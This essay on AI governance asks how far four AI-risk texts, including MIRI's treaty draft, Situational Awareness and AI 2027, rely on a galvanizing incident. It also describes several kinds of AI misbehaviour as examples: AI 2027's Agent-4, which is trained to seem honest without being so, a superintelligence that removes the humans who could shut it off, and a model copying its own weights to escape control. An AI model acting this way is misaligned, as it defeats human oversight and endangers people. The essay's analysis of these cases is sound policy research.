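# Dependence on a galvanizing AI incident in plans for halts, licensing and nationalization

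## The four plans and what they ask of governments

Since 2024, researchers and campaigners worried about advanced artificial intelligence have published several detailed accounts of how governments should, or probably will, take control of its development. The measures include an international ban on building stronger systems, a regulator that can refuse companies permission to train them, and a state-run AI project on the scale of the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Governments seldom do such things in ordinary times, so perhaps they will act only after a galvanizing incident, meaning an event involving AI that makes them willing to take drastic action they would otherwise refuse.

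Four texts cover most of the range. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in California, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. The campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* (2024). Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is a book-length series of essays, and *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, is a month-by-month story about the near future.

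### The technology they expect

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that performs at human level in all kinds of cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues expect AGI to come first, and one of their worries about it is how quickly superintelligence could follow. Once an AI can do an AI researcher's job, a company can set thousands of copies to work on a better AI, which will then do that job even better.

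Aschenbrenner measured AI progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that training computation grows by about half an order of magnitude a year and that better algorithms add about another half, for a combined tenfold increase every year. He expected further gains from turning chatbots into agents that carry out tasks by themselves. Extending these trends, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and argued that hundreds of millions of AGIs could then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that this timetable rests on assumptions that need much more scrutiny.

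*AI 2027* centres on the same loop. At a fictional company, OpenBrain, AI makes algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, 10 times by June 2027 and about 50 times by September, and superintelligence arrives that December. In a November 2025 note, Kokotajlo and his co-authors explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. MIRI's researchers are vaguer about dates. In *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the subject, they would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. *A Narrow Path* depends less on any date, because it argues for acting at once on the grounds that companies are already investing to build superintelligence. Even the slower forecasts that Scher and colleagues cite, with medians between 2028 and 2033 for automating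 AI research, leave a government little time to pass laws, train inspectors and negotiate with its rivals.

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals other than those its developers intended. It can arise because developers do not write a modern AI's goals into it directly. Training automatically adjusts billions or trillions of numerical weights until the system scores well, and engineers cannot read the finished weights to learn its goals. *AI 2027* gives an example in which OpenBrain trains a system called Agent-4 mostly by rewarding success at difficult tasks. A small part of the training rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions it cannot distinguish honest answers from those that only look honest, and Agent-4 ends up with whatever goals score best.

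MIRI argues that a misaligned superintelligence would threaten human life even if its goals had nothing to do with people, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with no humans around who might switch the system off or retrain it. MIRI compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which captures its opponent's pieces without any ill will, because that helps it win.

Regulators need something they can measure, and the usual choice is the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as much. The measure is imperfect because the same amount of computation yields a more capable system as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues set their limits low because, as they admit, nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous.

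### The four texts

MIRI fears that misaligned AI will cause human extinction. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response soon. Under the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids developing superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, which might take decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists an alarming crisis or near miss as one of several developments that might persuade governments.

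*A Narrow Path* starts from the same fear. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, wrote it with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. In a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, he described it as a plan for humanity to survive superintelligence and flourish afterwards. In the first of its three phases, countries immediately pass laws and set up institutions meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. In the second, they create international bodies so that rivalry between states does not undo this work. In the third, they develop a science of AI that stays under human control. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a MIRI comparison of such plans, highlights the licensing regime, the ban on AI that improves itself and the requirement that developers justify the safety of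 their systems. ControlAI takes its case directly to legislators.

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the control of superintelligent systems at OpenAI before publishing his essays in June 2024. He takes misalignment seriously but considers it manageable, and his greatest fear is geopolitical. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), he argues that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence would be militarily decisive even against a nuclear power, that a dictatorship could use it to make its rule permanent, and that a close race would leave no margin for safety. He calls a safety treaty with China "fanciful". He expects an American government project by 2027 or 2028, once AI progress becomes too obvious for Washington to ignore. In *IV. The Project* (2024), he expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions on chips and power, and the democracies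 to form a coalition.

Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly of OpenAI, wrote *AI 2027* (April 2025) with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The danger in the story comes from misaligned AI combined with an arms race that makes everyone reluctant to stop and check. After the press obtains a leaked memo about Agent-4, the American government puts its own people into OpenBrain's management. The reader can then choose a "race" or a "slowdown" ending.

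### What the measures would cost a government

A halt is an enforced international stop to the development of more capable general AI. It has to be international because, Scher and colleagues estimate, the nearest Chinese company might catch up after only about six months if the United States paused alone. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would probably catch up after a couple of years.

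Under MIRI's draft agreement, states would move every cluster of more than 16 top-grade AI chips into monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. States would also ban some lines of computer science research. Any sizeable training run that remained legal would need on-site approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The governing council would decide by unanimity, so the United States and China would each give the other a veto over the rules. As a last resort, the agreement permits cyberattacks and military strikes on facilities that are developing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that their halt would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information, open some paths to authoritarian abuse, and hurt both industry and financial markets, but they think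 racing ahead would be worse.

Licensing requires a regulator's permission to build or run AI above a set level of computation or capability. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for governments, proposes three licences. Developers would need one to train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and data centres and cloud providers would need one to operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Firms that build applications on a licensed model would need the third, which they would get automatically unless they made the model significantly more capable. Some bans would apply at any size, including those on superintelligence and on AI systems that improve other AI systems. The regulator could revoke licences, delete models and pursue offenders under criminal law.

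The gap between the two sets of limits shows how much more a halt demands:

| Training computation (FLOP) | Rule or model |
|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI: monitoring and approval begin |
| 3 × 10²³ | GPT-3 |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI: all new training above this level banned |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 10²⁵ | ControlAI: training licence required |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 |

Repeating GPT-4's training run would require a licence under ControlAI's scheme, while under MIRI's it would be twenty times over the limit. Licensing is also politically easier because one country can begin alone with an ordinary statute, and most commercial AI can continue. It still demands far more than the voluntary promises that companies made at the AI safety summits of 2023 and 2024. A legislature would have to outlaw a product that some of the world's richest firms openly intend to build, and it would have to worry that firms abroad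 were under no such rule.

Nationalization means state control of leading AI development, whether through joint management, defence contracts or outright ownership. Aschenbrenner uses the word more narrowly, writing in *IV. The Project* that his government project need not be literal nationalization and might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Congress would still have to find trillions of dollars, and several hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave their jobs. Governments also fear damaging an industry that is doing well without them. When the President in *AI 2027* considers full nationalization in early 2027, industry advisers warn of such damage, and the President settles for extra security requirements in a defence contract.

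So each measure needs political will, meaning that those in power are ready to adopt a policy despite the losses it causes, and to keep to it. Shareholders, laboratories, generals and allies would bear those losses early and could identify them. The benefit of a halt or a licence is that it prevents a catastrophe, but ministers cannot show voters a catastrophe that was prevented. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

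### Plans and forecasts

Only two of the four texts, those from MIRI and ControlAI, are plans in the strict sense, because they recommend what they describe. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the companion to MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out what governments could sign "if they recognized the dangers". MIRI's recommendation does not depend on whether they will.

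Kokotajlo and his co-authors state that *AI 2027* aims for predictive accuracy and is "not a recommendation." They repeat the warning for the slowdown ending, which many readers might take for advice. They think slowing down is better than racing, but they do not endorse much of what the characters do in either branch. Their own advice came later, in a July 2026 plan for delaying superintelligence to 2040.

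Aschenbrenner is harder to place because he both forecasts a government project and advocates it. He says twice in *IV. The Project* that his main claim is descriptive, that the project is coming whether anyone likes it or not. But in the same essay he calls it the only sane option and adds that, if it is inevitable, it had better come early. *V. Parting Thoughts* (2024), the closing essay, ends with a call to duty. A reader who doubts his forecast may still accept his advice.

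Dependence on an incident means something different for a plan than for a forecast. A plan is meant to persuade governments, and it depends on an incident if it has no other way to do so. A forecast isn't meant to persuade anyone, so the test is whether the government would still act without the incident, given the other causes the forecast describes. Sometimes it would, but later. A scenario can also include an incident because vivid events make a good story, even though pressures that were already building account for most of the government's response. If the incident never happens, a plan that needed it won't be adopted, while a forecast that needed it will be wrong, and anyone who relied on it will have waited for government action that isn't coming.

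The questions for each of the four texts are whether government action requires an incident, what size and kind of incident would be enough, and what happens if none occurs.

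## What counts as a galvanizing incident, and how a plan can depend on one

A galvanizing incident is a datable event that changes what governments are willing to do and that the people reacting to it believe involves AI. The definition leaves out other causes of political change because otherwise every plan would depend on an incident, and the plans could not be compared on this point. Years of lobbying or research that accumulates gradually do not qualify. Even a severe cyberattack is not a galvanizing incident if a minister cites it in support of a law that parliament was about to pass anyway.

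A government alarmed by a galvanizing incident may halt AI development, or it may take over the leading companies and build faster. A warning shot is a galvanizing incident that reveals a danger early enough, and does little enough harm, that governments can still prevent the worst outcome. A disaster caused by a misaligned superintelligence that already ran its own factories might alarm every government in the world and still come too late to be a warning shot.

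### Five kinds of event

Most people probably think first of mass harm, in which an AI system, or someone using one, kills many people or cripples something society relies on. One rough yardstick among people who worry about AI is an event about as sudden as the attacks of September 11, 2001, at least a tenth as shocking and deadly, and widely blamed on AI. Those attacks killed almost 3,000 people, so the yardstick implies at least about 300 deaths. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Regulators around the world grounded that model for more than a year, while the rest of aviation carried on. An AI disaster of the same size might likewise end one product without stopping the rest of the industry.

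In a near miss, serious harm almost happens, and luck or an alert engineer prevents it. The most important example for people who fear misalignment is an AI caught trying to escape its developer's control. Near misses can change policy. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody, yet regulators tightened their rules for every American reactor.

A capability milestone is a demonstration of AI's abilities that changes minds without harming anyone. The Soviet satellite Sputnik had this effect in 1957, and within a year Congress had created NASA. An AI that did a week of a senior official's work in an afternoon might persuade that official just as much, even if the public never heard of it.

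A whistleblower's disclosure differs from the other kinds of incident because the public learns suddenly of a danger that may already be months old. The leaked memo in *AI 2027* is an example, since Agent-4 was misaligned before the press wrote about it.

The last kind is theft by a rival state, such as foreign spies copying the weights of a leading model. Theft hurts nobody directly, but it shortens the owner's lead, and the obvious responses are tighter security and faster work. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb built partly from stolen American designs, and a few months later President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. The theft of a model would therefore suit a plan for nationalization much better than a plan for a halt.

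These kinds can overlap, as when an employee reveals a near miss that the company had kept quiet. The galvanizing incident is then whichever part the government reacted to. It was the near miss if ministers would have reacted just as strongly to an official announcement of it, and the disclosure if the cover-up is what outraged them.

### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists studied how shocking events affect legislation long before modern AI. John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a 1984 book based on interviews with people who worked on American health care and transport. In Kingdon's account, problems compete for officials' attention while specialists work out possible solutions more or less separately. Political conditions change independently, with elections, interest groups and the public mood. A "policy window"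 is a short period when advocates can attach a ready policy to a pressing problem because political conditions are favourable.

Officials usually don't notice a problem until something draws their attention to it, and a focusing event can do that. Kingdon used the term for a crisis or disaster, but also for a symbol that suddenly catches on and for a policymaker's personal experience, as Birkland points out in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019). The CAT scanner, for example, became a symbol of rising medical costs. Kingdon thought such symbols work because they sum up something that people already vaguely sense.

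A worsening statistic, such as the unemployment rate, can also open a policy window, so a plan may depend on a window without depending on an incident. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), many windows open but most close before anyone uses them, because attention shifts to another problem. Advocates may therefore need to have a solution ready before anyone is interested in it.

Thomas Birkland narrowed Kingdon's idea in 1997 so that researchers could measure it. He defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a particular area or community, or reveals that such harm is possible. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at virtually the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) adopts this definition. In the 2019 paper, Birkland proposed dropping symbols and personal experiences from the concept because they have no definite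 time and place. He also noted that researchers mostly use the term for events outside the main actors' control, which rules out a protest march that campaigners have planned.

Mass harm from AI easily fits Birkland's definition. A capability milestone often does not, because a company chooses when to release a model and may show it to officials well before the public sees it. Theft usually doesn't fit either, at least until someone announces it, because the intelligence services may know about it for months. Kingdon's looser definition includes personal experiences, so a private demonstration that shakes a president counts as a focusing event. Kingdon's definition is therefore the better guide to a plan in which a handful of officials decide, while Birkland's suits a plan that relies on legislators, who answer to voters and read the same news as everyone else.

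The word "potential" in Birkland's definition matters because researchers can list an event's features on the day it happens, but must wait to learn how much attention it attracts and what that attention leads to. Birkland looks at the two years after an event. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. DeLeo and colleagues observe that school shootings get just as firm a place on the agenda but seldom change the law, because both sides of a bitter dispute quickly offer their own account of the problem. The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 revived the debate about nuclear power in several countries, but they drew different conclusions from it. Birkland judges that events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, but do not create new policies by themselves.

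The same caution applies to galvanizing incidents, because they are defined by their effect on governments. Nobody can tell that an incident is galvanizing until governments have reacted. An author who includes one in a plan can only describe a potentially galvanizing incident, and should give a reason to think it would move the people who have to act.

### Eight conditions for a successful warning shot

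Researchers who want AI development to stop have listed eight conditions that a warning shot would have to meet to bring about effective action. The event has to be likely, and it has to be timely, coming while prevention is still possible. It also has to be visceral, so that it makes an impression on people. In 2021, for example, drivers in the south-eastern United States queued for petrol after criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's billing systems and the company shut down its pipeline. Most people outside the security profession took far less notice of a 2015 cyberattack that left about 230,000 Ukrainians without power for a few hours. The event should also be sudden, so that people experience a single moment of alarm, and unexpected, well outside what they had thought plausible.

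The remaining conditions concern how people respond to the event. They must attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was responsible. The event must also cause a backlash against further AI development, since a shock can just as easily create demand for better AI defences. Finally, advocates must have a worked-out policy ready and be in a position to promote it.

The list comes from reasoning about how people react, not from a statistical study, and some of its conditions are firmer than others. Its originators allow that society might wake up without a sudden event, though they think this would be much harder. They leave out the condition that a response be available when they grade particular disasters such as pandemics, because availability depends more on earlier preparation than on the incident. The backlash condition applies only to plans for restraint. For a government AI project, enthusiasm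 would work as well as backlash or better.

This list conflicts with the research on disasters. It requires a sudden incident for fear that people will become habituated, losing their alarm when warning signs arrive gradually or repeatedly. But DeLeo and colleagues report evidence that single events tend not to open policy windows, which open instead as experience of a problem accumulates. If they are right, a series of small AI incidents would make legislation more likely, rather than making people indifferent as the list assumes. Each view could be right in different cases. People in a town that has flooded three times know what is wrong and roughly what to build, but three minor AI incidents with different causes might leave legislators with no clear idea of what to fix.

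### Three hard cases

Three hypothetical cases that are hard to classify show where the definitions differ. In the first, police arrest a group that has used an AI model to plan a poison attack on a city's water supply. In the second, a company's engineers catch a model copying its own weights to an outside computer, where its developer could not switch it off. The third is gradual job loss, in which AI replaces a few per cent of office workers every year. None meets the September 11 yardstick, because nobody dies suddenly. The table gives a rough assessment of each case against seven of the eight conditions, leaving out the availability of a response.

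| Condition | Foiled attack | Model caught copying itself | Gradual job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes | Uncertain | Yes |
| Timely | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Visceral | Weakly | Weakly | For those affected |
| Sudden | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unexpected | Uncertain | To most people | No |
| Attributed to AI | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| Backlash | Uncertain | Probably | Yes |

The foiled attack could meet Birkland's definition, which includes events that merely suggest harm, if the police announce it promptly. Attribution is easier than it would be after many successful attacks, because investigators may have the plotters' computers and their conversations with the model. But the police can claim that foiling the attack shows their methods work, and the AI company can claim the same for its safeguards if it helped catch the plotters. A legislator who hears both claims may well vote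 for more policing and leave AI development alone.

Whether a self-copying model would galvanize people depends largely on the details. A model that defeated security measures on its own initiative would be strong evidence of both technical skill and misalignment, while one that talked about escaping after a tester coaxed it to would convince few people. But the company would know first, and might say nothing or describe the episode as a software fault, so the public would learn of it only if someone disclosed it. Timing is a worse problem, because a model able to get past one company's defences might already have got past another's unnoticed. The evidence might also alarm experts without alarming most people, who would see only a few lines in a computer log.

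Gradual job loss has no date, so it doesn't meet Birkland's definition and is not a galvanizing incident. It can still have large political effects. DeLeo and colleagues studied a comparable case, the Covid-19 pandemic, by counting mentions of it and of earlier outbreaks in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* between 1995 and 2020. They found that Covid-19 profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the press, although it was not sudden and did not surprise experts. They also note that bad figures can have almost the same effect as an event if they accumulate quickly enough, as they did in the 2009 swine flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic. If AI replaced a tenth of a country's office workers in six months, the distinction between a trend and an incident would matter little. The government's response would still be unclear, because ministries' existing policies for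 unemployment are benefits and retraining, and a minister could spend heavily on both without doing anything about the companies that build AI.

So Birkland's definition mainly helps to judge whether an event will attract attention, and the eight conditions concern what that attention leads to. A plan for a halt needs to address both.

### Four degrees of dependence

A plan can depend on an incident to different degrees. In the strongest case, the drastic action would never happen without one. In a weaker case, an incident only speeds up an action that other causes would produce later. In a still weaker case, an incident could help the plan, perhaps by winning a stricter rule or a larger budget, but the main action would happen at about the same time anyway. A plan does not depend on an incident at all if one would change none of its steps.

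Authors do not always state which of these they mean. A simple test is to remove the incident from the plan and check, for each later step, whether anything left would still cause it.

A hypothetical plan would license large AI training runs in a country where 70 of the legislature's 200 members already support licensing.

1. Lawyers draft a bill, and engineers work out how to inspect data centres.
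2. Campaigners brief every legislator.
3. An AI system carries out a cyberattack that shuts hospitals in three cities for a week, and forty patients die.
4. Another 40 legislators come out in support, and the bill passes with 110 votes.
5. A regulator opens and hires inspectors.
6. The regulator refuses a licence for a dangerous training run, and the company cancels it.

Without the attack in step 3, the bill and the briefings still happen, because they came earlier, but step 4 has no cause. The campaigners have already spoken to every legislator and still have only 70 votes, and the plan includes no other reason for anyone to change sides. Without the vote there is no regulator and no refusal, so the plan requires an incident.

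Small changes to the plan alter how much it depends on the attack. If the campaigners won over ten legislators a year by persuasion alone, they would gain the 31 they need for a majority in the fourth year, and the attack would only make the bill pass sooner. If 120 legislators supported the bill from the start, it would pass without the attack, which might still help by persuading them to add tougher penalties. If an old product-safety law already let a minister demand licences by issuing a notice, and the minister had firmly decided to do so, the attack would make no difference.

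A plan's timetable can also determine whether it depends on an incident. Suppose a plan forecasts superintelligence within two years, but its campaigners need more than three to build a majority. A licence introduced in the fourth year would be too late, so the plan requires the attack even if it describes the attack as only bringing the vote forward. This will matter for several of the published plans, given how soon they forecast superintelligence.

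The test has to remove every event of the same kind, because a plan that would work equally well with next year's cyberattack still requires a cyberattack. Replacing the attack with a smaller one shows how large an incident the plan needs. If the police had foiled the attack on the hospitals and that had changed only 15 legislators' minds, the bill would have received 85 votes and failed. This plan therefore needs a successful attack or something equally persuasive.

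Some plans mention no incident, so there is none to delete. Step 4 might read, "Once legislators recognize the danger, they pass the bill," without saying how they come to recognize it. A disaster could convince them, but so could a capability milestone or a very good campaign. The omission therefore doesn't show that the authors are counting on a disaster. To find out whether they are, the reader has to look at what else they have written about how governments change their minds.

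The steps after the vote need the same check, since political will includes keeping to a policy once it becomes expensive. Birkland observes that after an event, opponents of change often try to delay it until alarm fades and people consider the costs. In the invented plan, the regulator might first refuse a licence two years after the attack. By then the company has hired lobbyists, and many of the 40 legislators who changed sides have moved on to other matters. If those legislators would overrule the regulator unless another incident frightened them, the plan depends on two incidents but includes only one.

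## Situational Awareness: visible capability as the trigger for a government project

Aschenbrenner expects the American government to take charge of AI once officials see what the technology can do, and nobody has to die first. In *IV. The Project* he describes a chain of events, roughly in this order:

1. In 2025 or 2026, AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving and brings big technology companies more than $100 billion a year.
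2. Some companies reach a value of $10 trillion, and excitement about AI is everywhere.
3. Leading scientists, executives and officials gradually agree that AGI is close and that superintelligence will soon follow.
4. Somewhere in the same period come the "first genuinely terrifying demonstrations". AI might help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, or hack critical systems by itself.
5. China probably starts a formidable AGI effort, and perhaps Americans discover that its spies have infiltrated their leading laboratories.
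6. Around 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington turns sombre, and officials ask whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI.
7. Between late 2026 and 2028 the project begins, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

If the advances of 2025 and 2026 don't convince Washington, Aschenbrenner expects stronger evidence in 2027 or 2028, when AI agents start to do the work of software engineers and other office staff. He admits that his account is heavily abbreviated and that a lot depends on how agreement forms and which warning shots occur. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a critical essay, quotes an interview in which he explained that he often tells the "modal story", or most likely course of events, because it is concrete. An event's place in the list therefore doesn't prove that he thinks the project depends on it.

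Aschenbrenner also has to explain why alarmed officials would choose a government project over ordinary regulation. He dismisses licensing and safety standards as a "category error". He argues that only the intelligence agencies could protect the laboratories from a determined Chinese espionage campaign, and that a chief executive should not command the most powerful weapon in the world. He adds that once AI is improving itself, someone would have to make wartime decisions, such as whether to delay a training run by three months over ambiguous safety measurements when China may have stolen the previous model. These are reasons why a government should run the project. He gives less support for his prediction that it would, mostly saying he is sure officials will see things his way.

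### Covid and the atomic bomb

The argument relies heavily on two historical analogies, the first of which is the American response to Covid. Aschenbrenner recalls that in late February 2020, when he was buying masks and betting against the stock market, the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than a tenth of GDP. He concludes that governments ignore an exponential trend until the threat is close, then respond crudely but on an enormous scale.

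Covid shows that a government can act drastically without a single shocking event, but the disease was already killing people. Italy had lost more than 1,000 by the time President Trump declared a national emergency on March 13, and well over 1,000 Americans had died when he signed the main relief law two weeks later. Most of the deaths were still to come, so officials were partly acting on a forecast, but they could check it against full hospitals. The officials in Aschenbrenner's scenario would have to act on test scores, revenue and demonstrations.

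AI is also advancing more slowly than the pandemic did. American Covid deaths rose about tenfold in ten days in March 2020, too fast for anyone to get used to them. Aschenbrenner estimates that effective computation for AI grows tenfold every year, which is slow enough for people to get used to each advance before the next.

His stock market comparison is weaker still. He observes that the 2020 crash made many people take Covid seriously, and he expects soaring technology shares to do the same for AI. Unlike a crash, which frightens legislators, a boom gives them a reason to leave the industry alone, because it makes their voters richer.

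The second analogy is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard saw early that a bomb might be possible, but other scientists mocked his appeals for secrecy. In 1939 he drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt, who set up an advisory committee on uranium, but not much followed. Enrico Fermi, a leading nuclear physicist, waited months for $6,000 of research money, about $135,000 today. Meanwhile, experimental results convinced more sceptics. Aschenbrenner writes that the British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, that the American committee ignored the British report for months, and that the full programme finally began in December.

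The Manhattan Project is much better evidence than Covid that a government can act without a harmful incident first. The US government committed itself based on calculations and laboratory results, before any atomic bomb had exploded and before Fermi's team achieved the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942. The officials in Aschenbrenner's scenario would have far more evidence to look at.

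But the atomic bomb programme grew quickly only in wartime. Roosevelt approved a larger effort in October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, but by then Europe had been at war for two years, the United States was arming, and many of the physicists were refugees who feared a German bomb. Earlier, when scientists had the idea but America still felt safe, the government provided only a committee and $6,000. Aschenbrenner thinks the AI project will come even without a major war, so rivalry with China would have to create the urgency that Nazi Germany created then.

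Wartime also made the money easier to find. The bomb cost about $2 billion, which Roosevelt's officials hid in the military budget, and Aschenbrenner notes that Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project. He wants Congress to approve the AI project, which he expects to cost trillions. Winning a public vote in peacetime for a sum a thousand times larger is much harder than persuading one president in private during a war.

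*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* describes another difference between AI and the atomic bomb. States could control the bomb because it needed uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which are scarce and hard to make, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them endlessly. An official who doubts that secrecy can last has less reason to pay for a secret project.

### Removing the incidents

Aschenbrenner introduces the discovery of a Chinese spy in an American laboratory with "perhaps", and everything else that alarms Washington in his account would still happen without it. Later in the essay he gives theft a larger role, calling it "fairly likely" to be a major factor in the final trigger because every member of Congress would have a strong opinion about it. He even says that the need for security is in some sense enough to justify the project by itself. He therefore thinks theft is the event most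 likely to end the argument in Washington, but the argument would still end without it, at a later date.

The galvanizing incident may well not take the form Aschenbrenner expects. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Chinese companies have kept up mainly by reading published research and working out American methods for themselves. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to OpenAI's o1, after spending a fraction of what the leading American laboratories spent. If a rival catches up this way, there is no break-in to outrage Congress, and locking down the laboratories would not stop the rival.

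Aschenbrenner's argument also works without the terrifying demonstrations, though removing them makes a bigger difference. These demonstrations are mostly capability milestones. A company can show, without anyone making a pathogen, that its model would help a novice make one, and it can demonstrate the model's hacking skill on a simulated network. A real attack would frighten officials at least as much, but the argument doesn't require one. Without any dramatic demonstration, scientists and officials would probably take longer to agree, but they would still see rising test results, growing revenue and the automation of office work, just as the physicists of 1940 saw one experiment after another.

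The forecast depends on visible capability. If progress stalled, or if companies kept their best systems secret, there would be nothing for a consensus to form around. The only remaining trigger would be superintelligence itself. Aschenbrenner is certain that the government would step in if a laboratory built one tomorrow, but by then it would be entering very late.

In terms of the four degrees of dependence, a harmful incident or a theft only speeds up Aschenbrenner's project, while official recognition of what AI can do is required. That recognition need not come from a datable event, and if it does, the event can be small and private, such as a classified briefing that shakes a defence secretary. Such an event would not be enough for the vote on trillions of dollars, because several hundred legislators would have to be as worried as the people in the briefing. A public scandal over theft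 might matter a great deal to them.

The forecast's premises are more vulnerable than the incidents it predicts. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compares the forecast to a series circuit, which goes dead if any component fails. AI has to arrive by about 2027, give its owner a decisive military advantage, and remain controllable. If officials doubt the military advantage, they can leave AI to the market however impressive it becomes. If they doubt that anyone can control it, a crash programme to build it looks reckless, and the terrifying demonstration that was supposed to prompt the programme becomes an argument for a halt.

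### The forecast in December 2026

Aschenbrenner attached dates to most of the chain, so it is possible to see how much of it has happened.

| Prediction | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats PhDs at problem-solving | 2025/26 | Correct |
| Technology companies worth $10 trillion | 2025/26 | Not in May 2026, when Nvidia was worth $5.2 trillion |
| Terrifying demonstrations | Before the project | Correct, at least for hacking |
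| Sombre mood in Washington | 2026/27 | Partly correct |
| Laboratories merge into a national effort | Late 2026 to 2028 | No sign of it |
| Congress appropriates trillions | Late 2026 to 2028 | No sign of it |
| Democracies form an AGI coalition | Around the same time | No sign of it |

Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have done well. When he wrote, the best score he could cite on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, was about 60%, and he expected models to master the test within a generation or two. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* records a score of 94.3% for one of Google's models by May 2026. It judges his political forecasts much more harshly, arguing that extending trends works for computing and energy, which follow fairly regular patterns, but fails for elections and alliances, which don't.

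Some policies have moved the other way. Aschenbrenner expected a government starting to take AGI seriously to keep the best chips away from China. In December 2025 President Trump instead announced that he would let Nvidia sell H200-class chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue, and in January 2026 officials ended the presumption that export licences for such chips would be refused. In November 2025 the administration had also approved the sale of 70,000 of Nvidia's more advanced chips to companies in the Gulf.

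The forecast has not failed, since the project's deadline is 2028. But the frightening capability arrived roughly on time, and officials noticed it. If recognizing such a capability leads governments to start a project as directly as Aschenbrenner believes, signs of one forming should be visible by now. Alternatively, recognition may lead governments to act in ways that depend on who is in office and which powers they already have.

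### Real steps towards state control

The Trump administration has borrowed the language of the Manhattan Project for its Genesis Mission, which the President ordered in November 2025. The mission directs the Department of Energy's national laboratories to use AI to speed up science. It gives government scientists better tools but doesn't bring OpenAI, Anthropic or Google under government direction. Stargate, a data-centre programme announced as a $500 billion plan, is a venture of OpenAI and private investors. Defence contracting comes closer to what Aschenbrenner described. Anthropic signed a $200 million defence contract, and its Claude became the first AI model cleared for classified networks. But the sum is tiny beside the trillions he expected, and the contract lets the government use a model without giving it any say in what the company builds next.

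On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to allow the military unrestricted access to the company's model, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Otherwise the Pentagon would either declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it adapt its model to military needs. The Act, passed in 1950, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. It was unclear how far the Act's powers extended, and an analysis in Lawfare argued that Congress, rather than the Pentagon or the company, should set the rules for military AI.

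Amodei refused, citing mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon applied the supply chain risk label instead of using the Act. In August a California judge ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But a month later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. That decision lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

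Hegseth's ultimatum is the closest example so far of the compulsion that a reluctant laboratory might face under Aschenbrenner's project. But it arose from a dispute over contract terms, not from a disaster or fear of superintelligence. It has pushed one of the leading laboratories out of defence work, whereas Aschenbrenner expected the government to bring them all in.

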